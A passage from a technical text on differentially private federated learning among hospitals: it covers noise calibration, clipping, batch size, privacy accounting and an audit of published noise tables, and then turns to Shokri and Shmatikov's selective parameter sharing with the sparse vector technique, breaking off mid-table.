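Jayaraman and colleagues brought these developments back to many parties. In their method, the parties use all their records in every round, add up their gradients inside a secure computation and draw the noise there, once. The quantity to protect is

(1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the inner sum runs over the nⱼ records of party j, the outer sum runs over the m parties, and ℓ is the loss. Replacing one of party j's records moves the inner sum by at most 2G, and so the whole average by at most 2G/(m nⱼ). This is largest for the smallest party, with n₁ records:

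2G/(m n₁)

In the running example this is 0.00004. Over T rounds, each coordinate of the average gradient needs noise with standard deviation

σ = 2G √(2T log(1/δ)) / (m n₁ ε)

For 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is 0.0042. This is only ten times the noise for a single release, because the required noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise vector for 20 weights has a length of about 0.019.

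The noise table in the 2018 paper gives a smaller figure, 0.00057 for 100 rounds, because its formula omits a factor of 2√log(1/δ), which is 5.3 at the experiments' δ of 0.001. If the experiments used the table's noise level, they were less private than stated. This δ is also very lax for 50,000 records, because it is fifty times 1/N.

A reviewer of the paper by Jayaraman and colleagues pointed to earlier work by Melissa Chase and others, in which the parties add up their gradients and their record counts separately. The sensitivity is then 2G/N, so a party with few records, such as a small clinic, no longer increases the noise.

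The same reviewer asked what the parties learn from seeing the weights after every round rather than only at the end. The noise formula already covers this, because it is derived assuming that all T noisy gradients are published, and anyone can compute the intermediate weights from those.

When each party adds noise to its own gradient, the records are better protected against observers who see less. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) compares the server, which sees every message, with a third party that sees only the averaged result. In a measure of privacy loss suited to Gaussian noise, the guarantee against the third party is √m times stronger, where m is the number of parties holding data. With 100 hospitals of equal size, noise that just meets their privacy requirement against the server gives a guarantee ten times stronger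 against the public.

### How many rounds

More rounds bring the weights closer to the minimum, but each round then needs more noise. In the running example, the curvature of J lies between 0.01 and 0.26, which gives upper bounds on both effects. The table uses 20 weights and a learning rate of 1/0.26, or 3.85. The distance left is how far the weights could still be from the minimum after training from zero without noise, and the last column is how far the noise moves the weights.

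| Rounds | Noise per coordinate per round | Distance left, at most | Shift from noise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0021 | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0030 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0042 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.0059 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 1,500 | 0.016 | 0 | 1.0 |

The best number of rounds is between 100 and 200. Jayaraman and colleagues prove their accuracy bound for a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of records, but they ran 1,500 rounds in their experiments. Another reviewer asked how they chose that number.

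For a small logistic regression, noisy gradients do not clearly reduce the noise, since adding noise once after averaging local classifiers moved the weights by only 0.16, but they do avoid the bias of averaging. In tests with 1,000 parties of 50 records each, the two methods of Jayaraman and colleagues did about equally well at detecting denial-of-service attacks. When predicting American veterans' donations, the way the data were split reduced the accuracy of averaging but not of noisy gradient descent.

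### The clipping bound

The noise is proportional to C, so halving the bound halves the noise, but clipping introduces bias. Suppose that at the best value of a single weight, one record has gradient 3 and three others have gradient −1. The gradients sum to zero, so training stays there. Clipping at 1 changes the sum to 1 − 3 = −2, which pushes the weight away from its best value in every round, and adding data does not fix this. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (2025) found this effect in logistic regression with three weights. It compared clipping with Mallows weights, which reduce the influence of extreme records according to their measurements alone. Clipping depends on the outcome as well, because a patient whom the classifier gets wrong has a larger gradient, and this dependence causes the bias.

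When every record has length 1, as in the running example at its limit, clipping at C = 1 has no effect. At C = 0.5, clipping affects exactly the records that the current classifier gets wrong. Slightly wrong and badly wrong predictions then count equally, but this may be acceptable because halving C also halves the noise.

For neural networks, Abadi and colleagues recommend setting the clipping threshold to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. That median depends on the records, so the parties should estimate it on public data or use part of the privacy budget to compute it.

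Clipping limits a record's influence only if the record does not affect any other record's gradient. Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, breaks this condition because it rescales each record's values according to the other records in the batch. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2025) reviews 74 medical studies and finds that most of those that report their normalisation method use group normalisation, which works on one record at a time, or another substitute for batch normalisation.

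### The batch size

For a fixed number of rounds, the noise in the average gradient is the same with small batches as with all the records. According to the main theorem of Abadi and colleagues, the noise on the sum must grow in proportion to q√(T log(1/δ))/ε, where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of rounds. Dividing the sum by the expected batch size, qN, cancels q. Small batches reduce computation but add sampling error.

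The theorem holds only when ε is below some constant times q²T. With 100 rounds and 5,000 records per round, q²T is 1. With 224 records per round, it is 0.002, so the noise for ε = 0.5 would have to be larger than the formula gives.

In the MNIST experiments, batch size had a large effect on accuracy, and the best size was roughly √N for N records. Abadi and colleagues also advise making about as many passes over the data as there are batches in each pass. For 50,000 records, this means batches of 224, or about two records per hospital, and 224 passes of 224 rounds each, about 50,000 rounds in total. An organisation training alone can manage that many, but a hundred hospitals that need a secure sum for every round will usually do better with large batches and a few hundred rounds.

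Sampling strengthens privacy only if observers do not know which records were used. Secure summation hides this when every hospital samples its own records. If whole hospitals took turns instead, everyone could see which hospitals' patients were used in each round.

### Several local steps between exchanges

The parties can communicate less by each taking several gradient steps before they average their weights, a method called federated averaging. Wei and colleagues note that averaging models typically takes fewer rounds than averaging gradients.

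Local steps complicate record-level privacy. After the first step, a changed record has changed the hospital's weights, so in the second step the gradients of all its other records change as well. For convex losses the damage is limited. Wu and colleagues use the fact that a gradient step on such a loss never drives two sets of weights further apart, provided the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the greatest curvature. After k steps on all n local records, one replaced record has therefore moved the weights by at most

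2kηG/n

The update is also up to k times as long as a single step, so the noise is no worse in proportion.

The convex bound does not hold for neural networks, because a small difference after the first step can grow. The only general bound is twice the maximum length of the whole update, 2kηC, which is 500 times the convex bound for a hospital with 500 records. Each hospital could add noise in every local step, but it would then need enough noise to protect its records without relying on noise from the other hospitals, and the benefit of a secure sum would be lost.

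The other remedy is party-level privacy, which needs only a bound on the whole update. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) reports that McMahan and others used it to train language models across many users with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Wei and colleagues list that experiment with up to 763,430 users and ε between 2.0 and 4.6. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) also uses party-level privacy, treating each bank or hospital as the protected unit. Party-level privacy requires heavy noise in this setting because there are so few parties.

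### Starting from a public model

The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits each gradient's length to C. In the running example with 100 rounds, the noise has length 0.019 for 20 weights, 0.095 for 512, and 3.0 for 500,000, which is three times the length of the longest possible average gradient.

*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* shows the consequence for party-level privacy. With n parties, d weights, a noise multiplier σ and average agreement a between the parties' updates, the ratio of signal to noise is about

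√(an/d)/σ

For 96 parties in full agreement and a network of 500,000 weights, this ratio is 0.014/σ. Such a network, trained from scratch, did no better than chance at noise levels that gave a meaningful privacy guarantee. Training only a small final layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network cut the number of trained weights by a factor of about 10,000, which raises the ratio a hundredfold. Accuracy then reached 85% of its non-private level on images and 81% on text, and the gap closed once ε reached about 10.

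Hospitals with X-ray images can use a public network, as Kirschte and colleagues did, but train the final classifier jointly. If the network turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers and the hospitals scale each vector to length 1, the noise calculations above apply unchanged.

Abadi and colleagues treated CIFAR-100, a related collection with other images and classes, as public, trained a network on it and kept the layers that detect visual patterns. Retraining the remaining layers on CIFAR-10 gave 67%, 70% and 73% accuracy at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% without noise. On MNIST, using a private procedure to compress each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers before training raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

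In medicine, private training often works only if the network is first pretrained on public data. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study in which networks trained from scratch with noisy gradients learned nothing useful. Pretrained networks, whose private training used data held in one place, kept most of their ability to rank chest X-rays. Their area under the ROC curve was 84.0% at ε = 0.5 and 87.4% at ε = 7.9, compared with 89.7% without privacy. The public data need not closely resemble the private data. Pretraining on general speech helped a classifier of speech disorders, and pretraining on everyday photographs helped one for brain scans.

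### Noise that partly cancels over time

The weights after t rounds depend on the sum of all the noisy gradients so far, so independent noise accumulates. The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes how to make later noise cancel part of the earlier noise. The method draws a matrix Z with one independent Gaussian row for each round and adds S⁻¹Z to the gradients instead of Z, where S is a lower triangular matrix that the designer chooses.

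A two-round example shows the effect of correlating the noise. The first gradient receives noise z₁ and the second receives z₂ − z₁/2, so their sum carries z₂ + z₁/2 instead of the z₂ + z₁ it would carry with independent noise. An observer can use the second release to learn something about z₁, so each draw needs 25% more variance for the same privacy if every record takes part in only one round. The variance of the sum is still 1.56 units instead of 2. If every record takes part in both rounds, the draws need 62.5% more variance than independent noise would, and the advantage disappears. Correlated noise therefore suits training in which each record appears in few rounds, but in this example it has no advantage for hospitals that use all their records in every round.

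Hospitals that each supply a share of the noise can apply the method by storing their earlier shares and subtracting part of them later, though dropouts again disrupt the cancellation. For parties that train without a central server, *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) gives a method that chooses the noise correlations to minimise error. It was much more accurate than earlier methods for this setting, which used whatever correlations researchers could prove private.

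### Reading the training curve

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal warn that training with noisy gradients is highly sensitive to the clipping bound, noise level, learning rate and batch size, and even to the type of neuron. A plot of the loss after each round often shows which of these choices is wrong.

In the running example with 100 rounds, lowering the learning rate from 3.85 to 1 reduces the shift from noise from 0.26 to 0.12. But it can also leave the weights 4.3 from the minimum when the privacy budget runs out, instead of 0.23. The loss curve looks smooth, but it is still falling when training has to stop.

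| What the curve does | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Still falls steadily when the budget runs out | Learning rate too low or too few rounds | Raise the learning rate first |
| Falls quickly, then jumps about at a high level | Too much noise for the learning rate, or C too high | Lower the learning rate or C, or stop earlier |
| Levels off smoothly but too high, even without noise | C too low | Raise C |
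| Stays at the level of guessing from the start | Too many weights for the noise | Train only the last layer |
| Falls on training records but rises on new ones | Noise or clipping may be missing | Check the code |

The last row is based on work by Abadi and colleagues. They found little difference between accuracy on training and test images when the gradients were noisy, but in ordinary training the gap widened with every pass. A wide gap at a small ε is therefore suspicious.

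Repeating the run with different random numbers can also show whether there is too much noise. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) trained classifiers of pump faults with privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to 0.2 per round. At ε = 0.01, all their private models did poorly and the results varied widely from run to run, which suggests that the noise had overwhelmed the data.

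Publishing the loss after every round can also leak information, because the loss depends on the hospitals' records. It is safer to choose the training settings on public or artificial data of similar size and difficulty.

### Recent results with several parties

Hernandez and colleagues also ran tests on small standard datasets divided among four parties. Each party protected its updates with record-level privacy at ε = 0.5 per round, for a total of about 3.7 over 50 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁶. They flipped 10% of the training labels to imitate recording errors. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect classifier scores 1.

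| Dataset | Pooled, no privacy | Private gradient descent | Best private method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 0.905 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Iris | 0.919 | 0.559 | 0.564 |
| Penguins | 0.996 | 0.637 | 0.774 |
| Seeds | 0.969 | 0.690 | 0.733 |

The losses are severe because each party held only a few dozen records and had to add all the noise needed to protect them itself. With four equal parties, a secure sum with a single draw of noise would have halved the noise. The true privacy loss is also above 3.7, because Hernandez and colleagues chose most settings by cross-validation on the training records and did not count this toward the privacy budget.

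Classifiers trained on larger medical datasets fare better. Among the federated studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review, a brain scan classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 78% at ε = 5.6. A lung cancer classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 81% at ε = 2.9, but to 78% at ε = 10. A smaller ε means more noise, which should not improve a classifier, so the difference between the two lung cancer runs probably reflects chance or different settings. The review's tables do not show whether these studies protected single records or whole hospitals, which makes their values of ε hard to compare.

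Studies in this field often leave out details. The review's overview includes 29 studies with noisy gradients. It lists no method of adding up the privacy loss for five of the nine that trained across institutions, compared with only three of the 20 that trained in one place.

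## Adding up the privacy loss over a whole training run

Each noisy gradient is a separate release computed from the same patients' records, and an observer can combine them. Towards the end of training the weights barely move, so the average gradient is almost the same from one round to the next. Averaging the last 50 noisy versions of it cuts the noise by a factor of about seven. A small ε per round therefore guarantees a patient very little privacy unless the ε for everything the parties reveal over the whole run is also small.

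In the running example, the privacy loss over 100 rounds with Gaussian noise of 0.0042 per coordinate should add up to ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Whether this total can be proved depends on the rule used to add the losses from each round.

### Basic and advanced composition

Replacing one record moves the average gradient by at most 0.00004. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.0042 makes one round (0.058, 10⁻⁸)-differentially private, by the classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism. Under basic composition, both parameters add up over 100 rounds, which gives ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

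That sum assumes the worst outcome in every round. The privacy loss of an outcome o is

Z = log(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o])

and it measures how strongly o points to D rather than D′. Random noise makes some rounds point to D and others to D′, so the losses partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Advanced composition makes use of this. In the form that follows from Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, T rounds with ε₀ each have a total of

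Tε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2T log(1/δ))

The formula assumes that each round is purely ε₀-private. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) gives rules for rounds with their own δ, which adds to the final δ. If half of the final δ of 10⁻⁶ goes to the rounds and half to the formula, ε₀ is 0.059 and the total ε is 3.4. For up to about 32 rounds, basic composition would give a smaller total ε than the formula.

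The result is still far above 0.5 because this method allows for rare outcomes twice. The 0.059 for each round already includes a safety margin of about six standard deviations of the privacy loss, and the formula then adds another of more than five for the total. It is better to add up the losses first and apply one margin at the end. Using (ε, δ) for every round also makes the best possible total intractable to compute in general when the rounds have different values of ε and δ, as Dwork and Rothblum (2016) point out in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*.

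### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Dwork and Rothblum tracked how the privacy loss is distributed, instead of only a limit on it. Bun and Steinke (2016), in a paper also called *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, reformulated the idea as zero-concentrated differential privacy. A procedure satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every α > 1,

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ)

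where E is the average over outcomes of M(D). The condition keeps large losses rare: Z exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)). Jayaraman and colleagues use three rules for it:

1. **Gaussian noise.** Noise with standard deviation σ on a quantity with sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
2. **Addition.** Two releases with ρ₁ and ρ₂ together have ρ₁ + ρ₂, even if the second depends on the result of the first.
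3. **Conversion.** A procedure with parameter ρ is (ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), δ)-differentially private for any δ above zero.

The first rule holds because, in the worst case, the privacy loss of Gaussian noise is normally distributed with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance twice the mean, so the inequality in the definition becomes an equality. The third rule comes from setting the tail probability e^(−λ²/(4ρ)) equal to δ and solving for λ.

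For one round of the running example, ρ is 0.00004²/(2 × 0.0042²) = 0.0000454. A hundred rounds have ρ = 0.00454, and the conversion gives

0.00454 + 2√(0.00454 × 13.8) = 0.505

ε slightly exceeds 0.5 because Jayaraman and colleagues leave out the first term when they solve for the noise. Raising the noise to 0.00424 brings ε down to 0.5. If the parties stop early, the privacy loss is smaller. After 25 of the 100 rounds, ε is about 0.25.

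Tighter conversions exist. With the one in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020), δ for a chosen ε is the smallest value, over all α > 1, of

e^((α−1)(αρ−ε)) · (1 − 1/α)^α / (α − 1)

This lowers the total to 0.41. When all the noise is Gaussian, no conversion from ρ is necessary. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that several Gaussian releases together are exactly as private as one Gaussian release with less noise. Here the 100 rounds are equivalent to a single release with noise of 0.00042. With μ = √T · Δ/σ, which is 0.095, the exact relation is

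δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At δ = 10⁻⁶ this gives ε = 0.38.

| Accounting method | Total ε with noise of 0.0042 | Noise needed for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 5.8 | 0.049 |
| Advanced composition | 3.4 | 0.027 |
| Zero-concentrated, simple conversion | 0.505 | 0.0042 |
| Zero-concentrated, tighter conversion | 0.41 | 0.0035 |
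| Exact calculation for Gaussian noise | 0.38 | 0.0032 |

The exact calculation requires knowing that the noise is Gaussian. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen and Pandey, 2026) derives the smallest μ that follows from ρ alone. For small ρ it is close to √(πρ), which is 0.119 here, compared with 0.095 from the exact calculation. A reviewer who knows only ρ therefore has to assume a μ about 25% larger than a reviewer who also knows that the noise is Gaussian.

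### Sampling records in secret

Suppose each hospital picks each of its records with probability q in every round. A record that stays out cannot influence that round. Take any outcome of the round, and let p be its probability when a certain patient's record stays out. If the record takes part, the probability is at most e^(ε₀)p, where ε₀ is the guarantee without sampling. The record takes part only with probability q, so for an observer who does not know the sample, the probability of the outcome is at most

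(1 − q)p + q·e^(ε₀)p = (1 + q(e^(ε₀) − 1))p

The round therefore has an ε of log(1 + q(e^(ε₀) − 1)), or about qε₀ when ε₀ is small. With q = 0.1, an ε₀ of 0.5 falls to 0.063. The same formula holds for replacing a record if ε₀ covers both replacing a record and leaving it out.

Capano and colleagues attribute the gain to uncertainty about which records are in the sample. In the running example with q = 0.1, about 5,000 records take part in each round, and replacing one of them moves their average gradient by 0.0004, ten times as far as before. If nobody else knows the samples, noise of 0.0042 still gives a total ε of about 0.5 over 100 rounds. Against an observer who knows them, a patient's total ε depends on how many rounds their record took part in. For a record in ten rounds, it is 1.6. The most frequently sampled of the 50,000 records takes part in about 24 rounds, which gives a total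 of 2.6.

The sample must therefore stay hidden from the aggregator, the other hospitals and the public, since the guarantee should hold against all of them. The patient's own hospital may know it, since it already holds the record. Colluding hospitals know their own samples, but these reveal nothing about an honest hospital's sample if each hospital draws its own. This protection fails if the hospitals share a random seed, because anyone who has the seed can reconstruct every sample. It also fails if a coordinator tells the hospitals which records to use. When two servers train on encrypted records from the hospitals, they also know the sample if they fetch each batch by record number.

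Zero-concentrated differential privacy works poorly with sampling because a single ρ has to cover every α, and at large α a sampled round is hardly more private than one that uses all the records. Programs therefore usually track Rényi differential privacy, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) calls the most widely used variant. For each α, the program adds up a separate bound over the rounds. At the end, it adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to each total and reports the smallest result.

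### Auditing a published noise table

A reader can use the three rules to calculate, in a few lines, the guarantee that a published noise level actually gives. A good example is the noise table of Jayaraman and colleagues, which is missing a factor. The table doesn't give δ, so the check uses 10⁻³, the value from their experiments, for which log(1/δ) is 6.91.

1. The theorem requires noise of 2G√(2T log(1/δ))/(m n₁ ε) = 2√(200 × 6.91)/25,000 = 0.00297.
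2. The table uses √(2T)·G/(m n₁ ε) = √200/25,000 = 0.00057.
3. With the table's noise, each round has ρ = 0.00004²/(2 × 0.000566²) = 0.0025, and 100 rounds have 0.25.
4. The conversion gives ε = 0.25 + 2√(0.25 × 6.91) = 2.88.

The noise in the table thus gives an ε of 2.9 under the simple conversion, instead of 0.5. The exact calculation for Gaussian noise still gives about 2.05, so the simple conversion does not explain the gap. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple conversion gives 4.0. The table's formula makes the total ρ equal to ε² for any number of rounds, so longer runs have the same error. The absence of δ from the formula is also reason to suspect an error, because Gaussian noise cannot satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0.

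The main text of the paper does not state which formula the experiments used. For the table, Jayaraman and colleagues also drew 1,000 noise samples and measured a standard deviation of 0.000572, so the program that drew them used the shorter formula, though the experiments may have used different code. Jayaraman and colleagues repeated the measured value on their conference poster, next to the statement that their methods spend 0.5 over the entire training. The research group's web page on the paper, *NeurIPS 2018*, links to the released code and a version with supplementary material. The noise level in the code would show which formula the experiments used, because for their 1,500 rounds the theorem requires 0.0115 and the shorter formula gives 0.0022.

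If the experiments used the shorter formula, the comparison favours noisy gradients over averaged classifiers, because the noise formula for averaged classifiers is not missing a factor. The comparison between the paper's two noisy-gradient methods would still be fair, because the table omits the factor for both.

The sensitivity also needs checking. One of the NIPS (2018) reviewers asked whether G could be 1. It can be for logistic regression on records of length at most 1. But the paper also used G = 1 to predict donations with a squared-error loss, whose gradient grows with the size of the error. Keeping G at 1 there requires clipping the gradient or limiting the weights. Without either, the noise does not guarantee any particular ε.

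### Other accounting mistakes

If a noise formula does not include the number of rounds, the privacy budget is usually per round, as in Rajkumar and Agarwal's method. Some papers state the budget per model parameter, a practice that Jayaraman and colleagues criticise in Shokri and Shmatikov's selective-sharing method. In both cases the reader should compute the total for the whole run before comparing budgets across methods.

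Many training programs shuffle the records and work through them in batches of equal size, but the privacy calculation assumes that every round draws a fresh random sample. With q = 0.1, a record has a 35% chance of being left out of all ten sampled rounds. If the records are shuffled into ten batches instead, each record is used exactly once, so an observer knows that it was used. Lynn Chua and colleagues showed in 2024 that the difference in privacy can be substantial.

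A shuffling option and a constant batch size in the code are signs that the program shuffles the records instead of sampling them independently. Independent sampling from a hospital's 500 records would give batches of varying size, mostly between 37 and 63. (Random samples of a fixed size are also possible, but need their own calculation.) A safe figure for a program that shuffles ignores any privacy gained by hiding which records are in each batch. In 100 rounds with ten batches per pass, each record is used ten times, which gives ε = 1.6 in the example instead of 0.5, though the true value may be lower than 1.6.

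**Hyperparameter tuning.** If the hospitals train with ten learning rates and keep the best classifier, they have used every record in ten training runs, so the total ρ is 0.0454 and ε is 1.6. To keep ε at 0.5, each run needs about 3.2 times as much noise. All ten runs count toward the privacy loss even if the hospitals keep the other nine classifiers secret. This is because the published classifier is bad only if all ten runs went badly. If one record can change the probability of a bad run by a factor of e^ε, it can change the probability of ten bad runs by a factor of e^(10ε).

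Choosing among the ten classifiers also adds to the privacy loss if the choice depends on patient records, though the added loss can be small. With 5,000 held-back records, the hospitals can publish each classifier's accuracy at a total of ε = 0.5 for those patients by adding noise of about 0.7 percentage points to each figure.

Using settings from published papers avoids the privacy loss from tuning only if those settings work on the new data. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments of 11 papers on private training. They reproduced all the reported results, but only seven of the methods kept their full improvements on other datasets or with other models. Scores also varied so much between runs that one lucky run could be mistaken for a new record. Repeating runs on public test data harms nobody, but a hospital that repeats runs on patient records must count every run toward the total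 privacy loss. If a paper reports carefully chosen settings and the ε of a single run, that ε probably leaves out the privacy loss from tuning.

**A large δ.** A quick way to check whether δ is too large is to multiply it by the total number of records. The product should be far below 1, but for the 2018 experiments it is 50. In the results that Bao and Bindschaedler compile, δ is 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million. The products are 0.5 and 1.0, which are not far below 1 either. There is little reason to use a large δ, because lowering it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ requires only about 1.4 times as much noise.

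**Retraining for a new party.** If a 101st hospital joins and the group trains again on all the records, ε for the patients of the first 100 hospitals rises from 0.505 to 0.72, although each run on its own meets the target. If 20 hospitals join one at a time and the group retrains each time, ε reaches 2.4 for the original patients. The group can limit the number of runs by admitting new hospitals once a year. It can also continue training from the published weights using only the new hospital's records. This does not raise the other patients' ε, but the noise then has to protect a record among 500 instead of 50,000.

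Anyone can also compare the classifiers from before and after a hospital joined. The noise hides each patient's contribution to the difference, but not necessarily what is unusual about the hospital as a whole. A reviewer can spot uncounted retraining by asking for the classifier's version history and adding up ρ over all versions that used the same records.

### What a complete privacy statement contains

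A complete statement lets a reader recompute the total. For the running example it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε = 0.505 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for replacing one record |
| Releases covered | All 100 noisy gradient sums and the final weights |
| Observers | The aggregator and up to 50 colluding hospitals, all following the protocol |
| Clipping bound and sensitivity of the sum | 1 and 2 |
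| Noise on the sum | Gaussian, standard deviation 210, from the honest hospitals alone |
| Sampling | None; every record takes part in every round |
| Accounting | Zero-concentrated differential privacy, simple conversion |
| Tuning | On artificial data only |
| Other releases from these records | None so far; one retraining planned, after which ε = 0.72 |
| Records per person | At most one; a person with three would have ε = 1.54 |

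The noise of 210 on the sum equals 0.0042 on the average over 50,000 records. The total ρ is 100 × 2²/(2 × 210²) = 0.00454, which gives an ε for any δ. If the noise is discrete, as secure sums require, the accounting has to use the privacy loss of that distribution instead of the Gaussian formula.

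## Sharing only selected parameters with the sparse vector technique

In noisy gradient descent, every party contributes to every weight in every round, and the noise grows with the number of weights. A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, many of which barely change during one pass over a party's records. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) proposed that each party send only the changes that matter most and add noise to them. The training procedure works well, but the privacy guarantee is far weaker than it appears from the published charts, because the ε on their axes applies to a single weight.

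### Exchanging part of a model

A parameter server stores a shared copy of the network's weights and counts how often the parties have updated each one. Every party also keeps its own copy and repeats four steps:

1. It downloads a chosen fraction of the shared weights, starting with those that have the highest counts, and overwrites its own values with them.
2. It trains for one epoch, which is one pass over its own records, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
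3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Shokri and Shmatikov call each difference a gradient, although it is the sum of many small steps.
4. It uploads a chosen fraction of these changes, clipped to between −γ and γ. It picks either the largest changes or a random selection of those above a threshold τ. The server adds them to the shared weights.

The parties don't have to synchronize their training. In one set of experiments they took turns, and in another each had a 50% chance of working from an outdated copy of the parameters. Shokri and Shmatikov argue that the lack of synchronization even helps, because parameter values from other parties make a network less likely to overfit its own small dataset.

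### Results without noise

Shokri and Shmatikov tested two kinds of network on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the best accuracies they report when training added no noise:

| Data and network | Pooled, all weights | Pooled, 10% of weights per step | Pooled, 1% | Pooled, 0.1% | One party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.17% | 99.14% | 98.71% | 96.45% | 93.16% |
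| SVHN, convolutional | 92.99% | 93.12% | 89.86% | 74.81% | 81.82% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.10% | 98.00% | 97.07% | 91.71% | 88.32% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 84.76% | 83.94% | 78.33% | 65.42% | 51.36% |

In their introduction, Shokri and Shmatikov present 99.14% and 93.12% as the accuracy when participants share 10% of their parameters. But both figures come from experiments on selective gradient descent, in which a single learner updated only the weights with the largest gradients at each step and exchanged nothing with other parties. On SVHN, the advantage over full training is 13 of 10,000 test images, which could be chance.

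The distributed experiments used 30, 90 or 150 parties, each with a random 1% of the training images. The results are shown only as curves. Shokri and Shmatikov report that parties who took turns training came close to the accuracy of training on pooled data, and that sharing even 1% of the parameter changes gave higher accuracy than training alone. The fraction shared affected accuracy more than the number of parties did.

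They also claim that sharing so few values, even without noise, gives much stronger privacy than any existing approach. Nothing in the procedure supports this, because an unprotected weight change is still computed from the party's records. Later attacks exploited such exchanges.

### The sparse vector technique

Both the uploaded values and the choice of which weights to upload depend on the records, so both need protection. Shokri and Shmatikov protected the choice with the sparse vector technique, which tests many values against a threshold and uses up privacy budget only for those it reports as above the threshold.

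Suppose the hospitals want to know which of 1,000 diagnoses occur in more than 1,000 of their 50,000 records, and expect at most ten to do so. Replacing one record changes each count by at most 1. If they publish all 1,000 counts at a total ε of 0.5, each count gets an ε of 0.0005 under basic composition, and the Laplace noise has a scale of 2,000, which is too large to tell which counts exceed 1,000.

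With the sparse vector technique, the parties add noise to the threshold once and keep the result secret. They then add fresh noise to each count and announce only whether it reaches the noisy threshold. They stop after c positive answers. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives a version in which the threshold noise has scale Δ/ε₁ and the noise on each count has scale 2cΔ/ε₂, where Δ is the sensitivity of one count. The total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂. With c = 10 and ε₁ = ε₂, the scales are 4 and 80 patients.

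Negative answers use no additional privacy budget because one shift of the threshold accounts for all of them. Replacing a record can raise every count by up to Δ, but if the threshold noise is also higher by Δ, every count that was below the threshold stays below it. Under Laplace noise, that shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε₁), regardless of the number of negative answers.

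For a positive answer, the threshold is now Δ higher and the count may have fallen by Δ, so the count's noise has to be 2Δ higher for the answer to stay positive. This shift changes the probability of each positive answer by a factor of up to e^(ε₂/c), and at most c such answers occur. The technique is therefore useful when most values lie below the threshold.

### The noisy upload, line by line

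Let c be the number of changes that a party uploads in an epoch, ε its budget for that epoch, and Δ the sensitivity of one weight change. The party proceeds as follows:

1. It draws threshold noise with scale 2cΔ/ε₁, where ε₁ = (8/9)ε.
2. It picks a weight at random and clips that weight's change to between −γ and γ.
3. It draws test noise with scale 4cΔ/ε₁ and adds it to the absolute value of the clipped change.
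4. If the sum is below τ plus the threshold noise, it returns to step 2 and keeps the same threshold noise.
5. Otherwise it draws new noise with scale 2cΔ/ε₂, where ε₂ = (2/9)ε, adds it to the change, clips the result to between −γ and γ, and uploads it.
6. It charges ε/c to the budget. After c uploads it stops. Until then, it returns to step 1 and draws new threshold noise.

The total privacy budget is ε, even though the fractions 8/9 and 2/9 add up to more than 1. In their text, Shokri and Shmatikov give the shares as 8/9 for selection and 1/9 for the released values. Laplace noise for c values with a budget of ε/9 needs scale 9cΔ/ε, which equals 2cΔ/ε₂ when ε₂ is (2/9)ε. The 2 in ε₂ only cancels the 2 in the noise formula.

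A party keeps testing weights until c of them pass, so it always uses its whole privacy budget, even when few changes are truly large. This loses much of the benefit of the sparse vector technique, which is that negative answers don't use up the budget.

### What a budget per parameter means

In the charts of accuracy against privacy, the horizontal axis shows ε/c, the budget per uploaded parameter, from 0.001 to 100. The convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 weights. If a party uploads a tenth of them, a budget of 1 per parameter adds up to about 10,550 per party per epoch:

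| Share uploaded | Weights uploaded | ε per epoch at 0.001 per parameter | ε per epoch at 1 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
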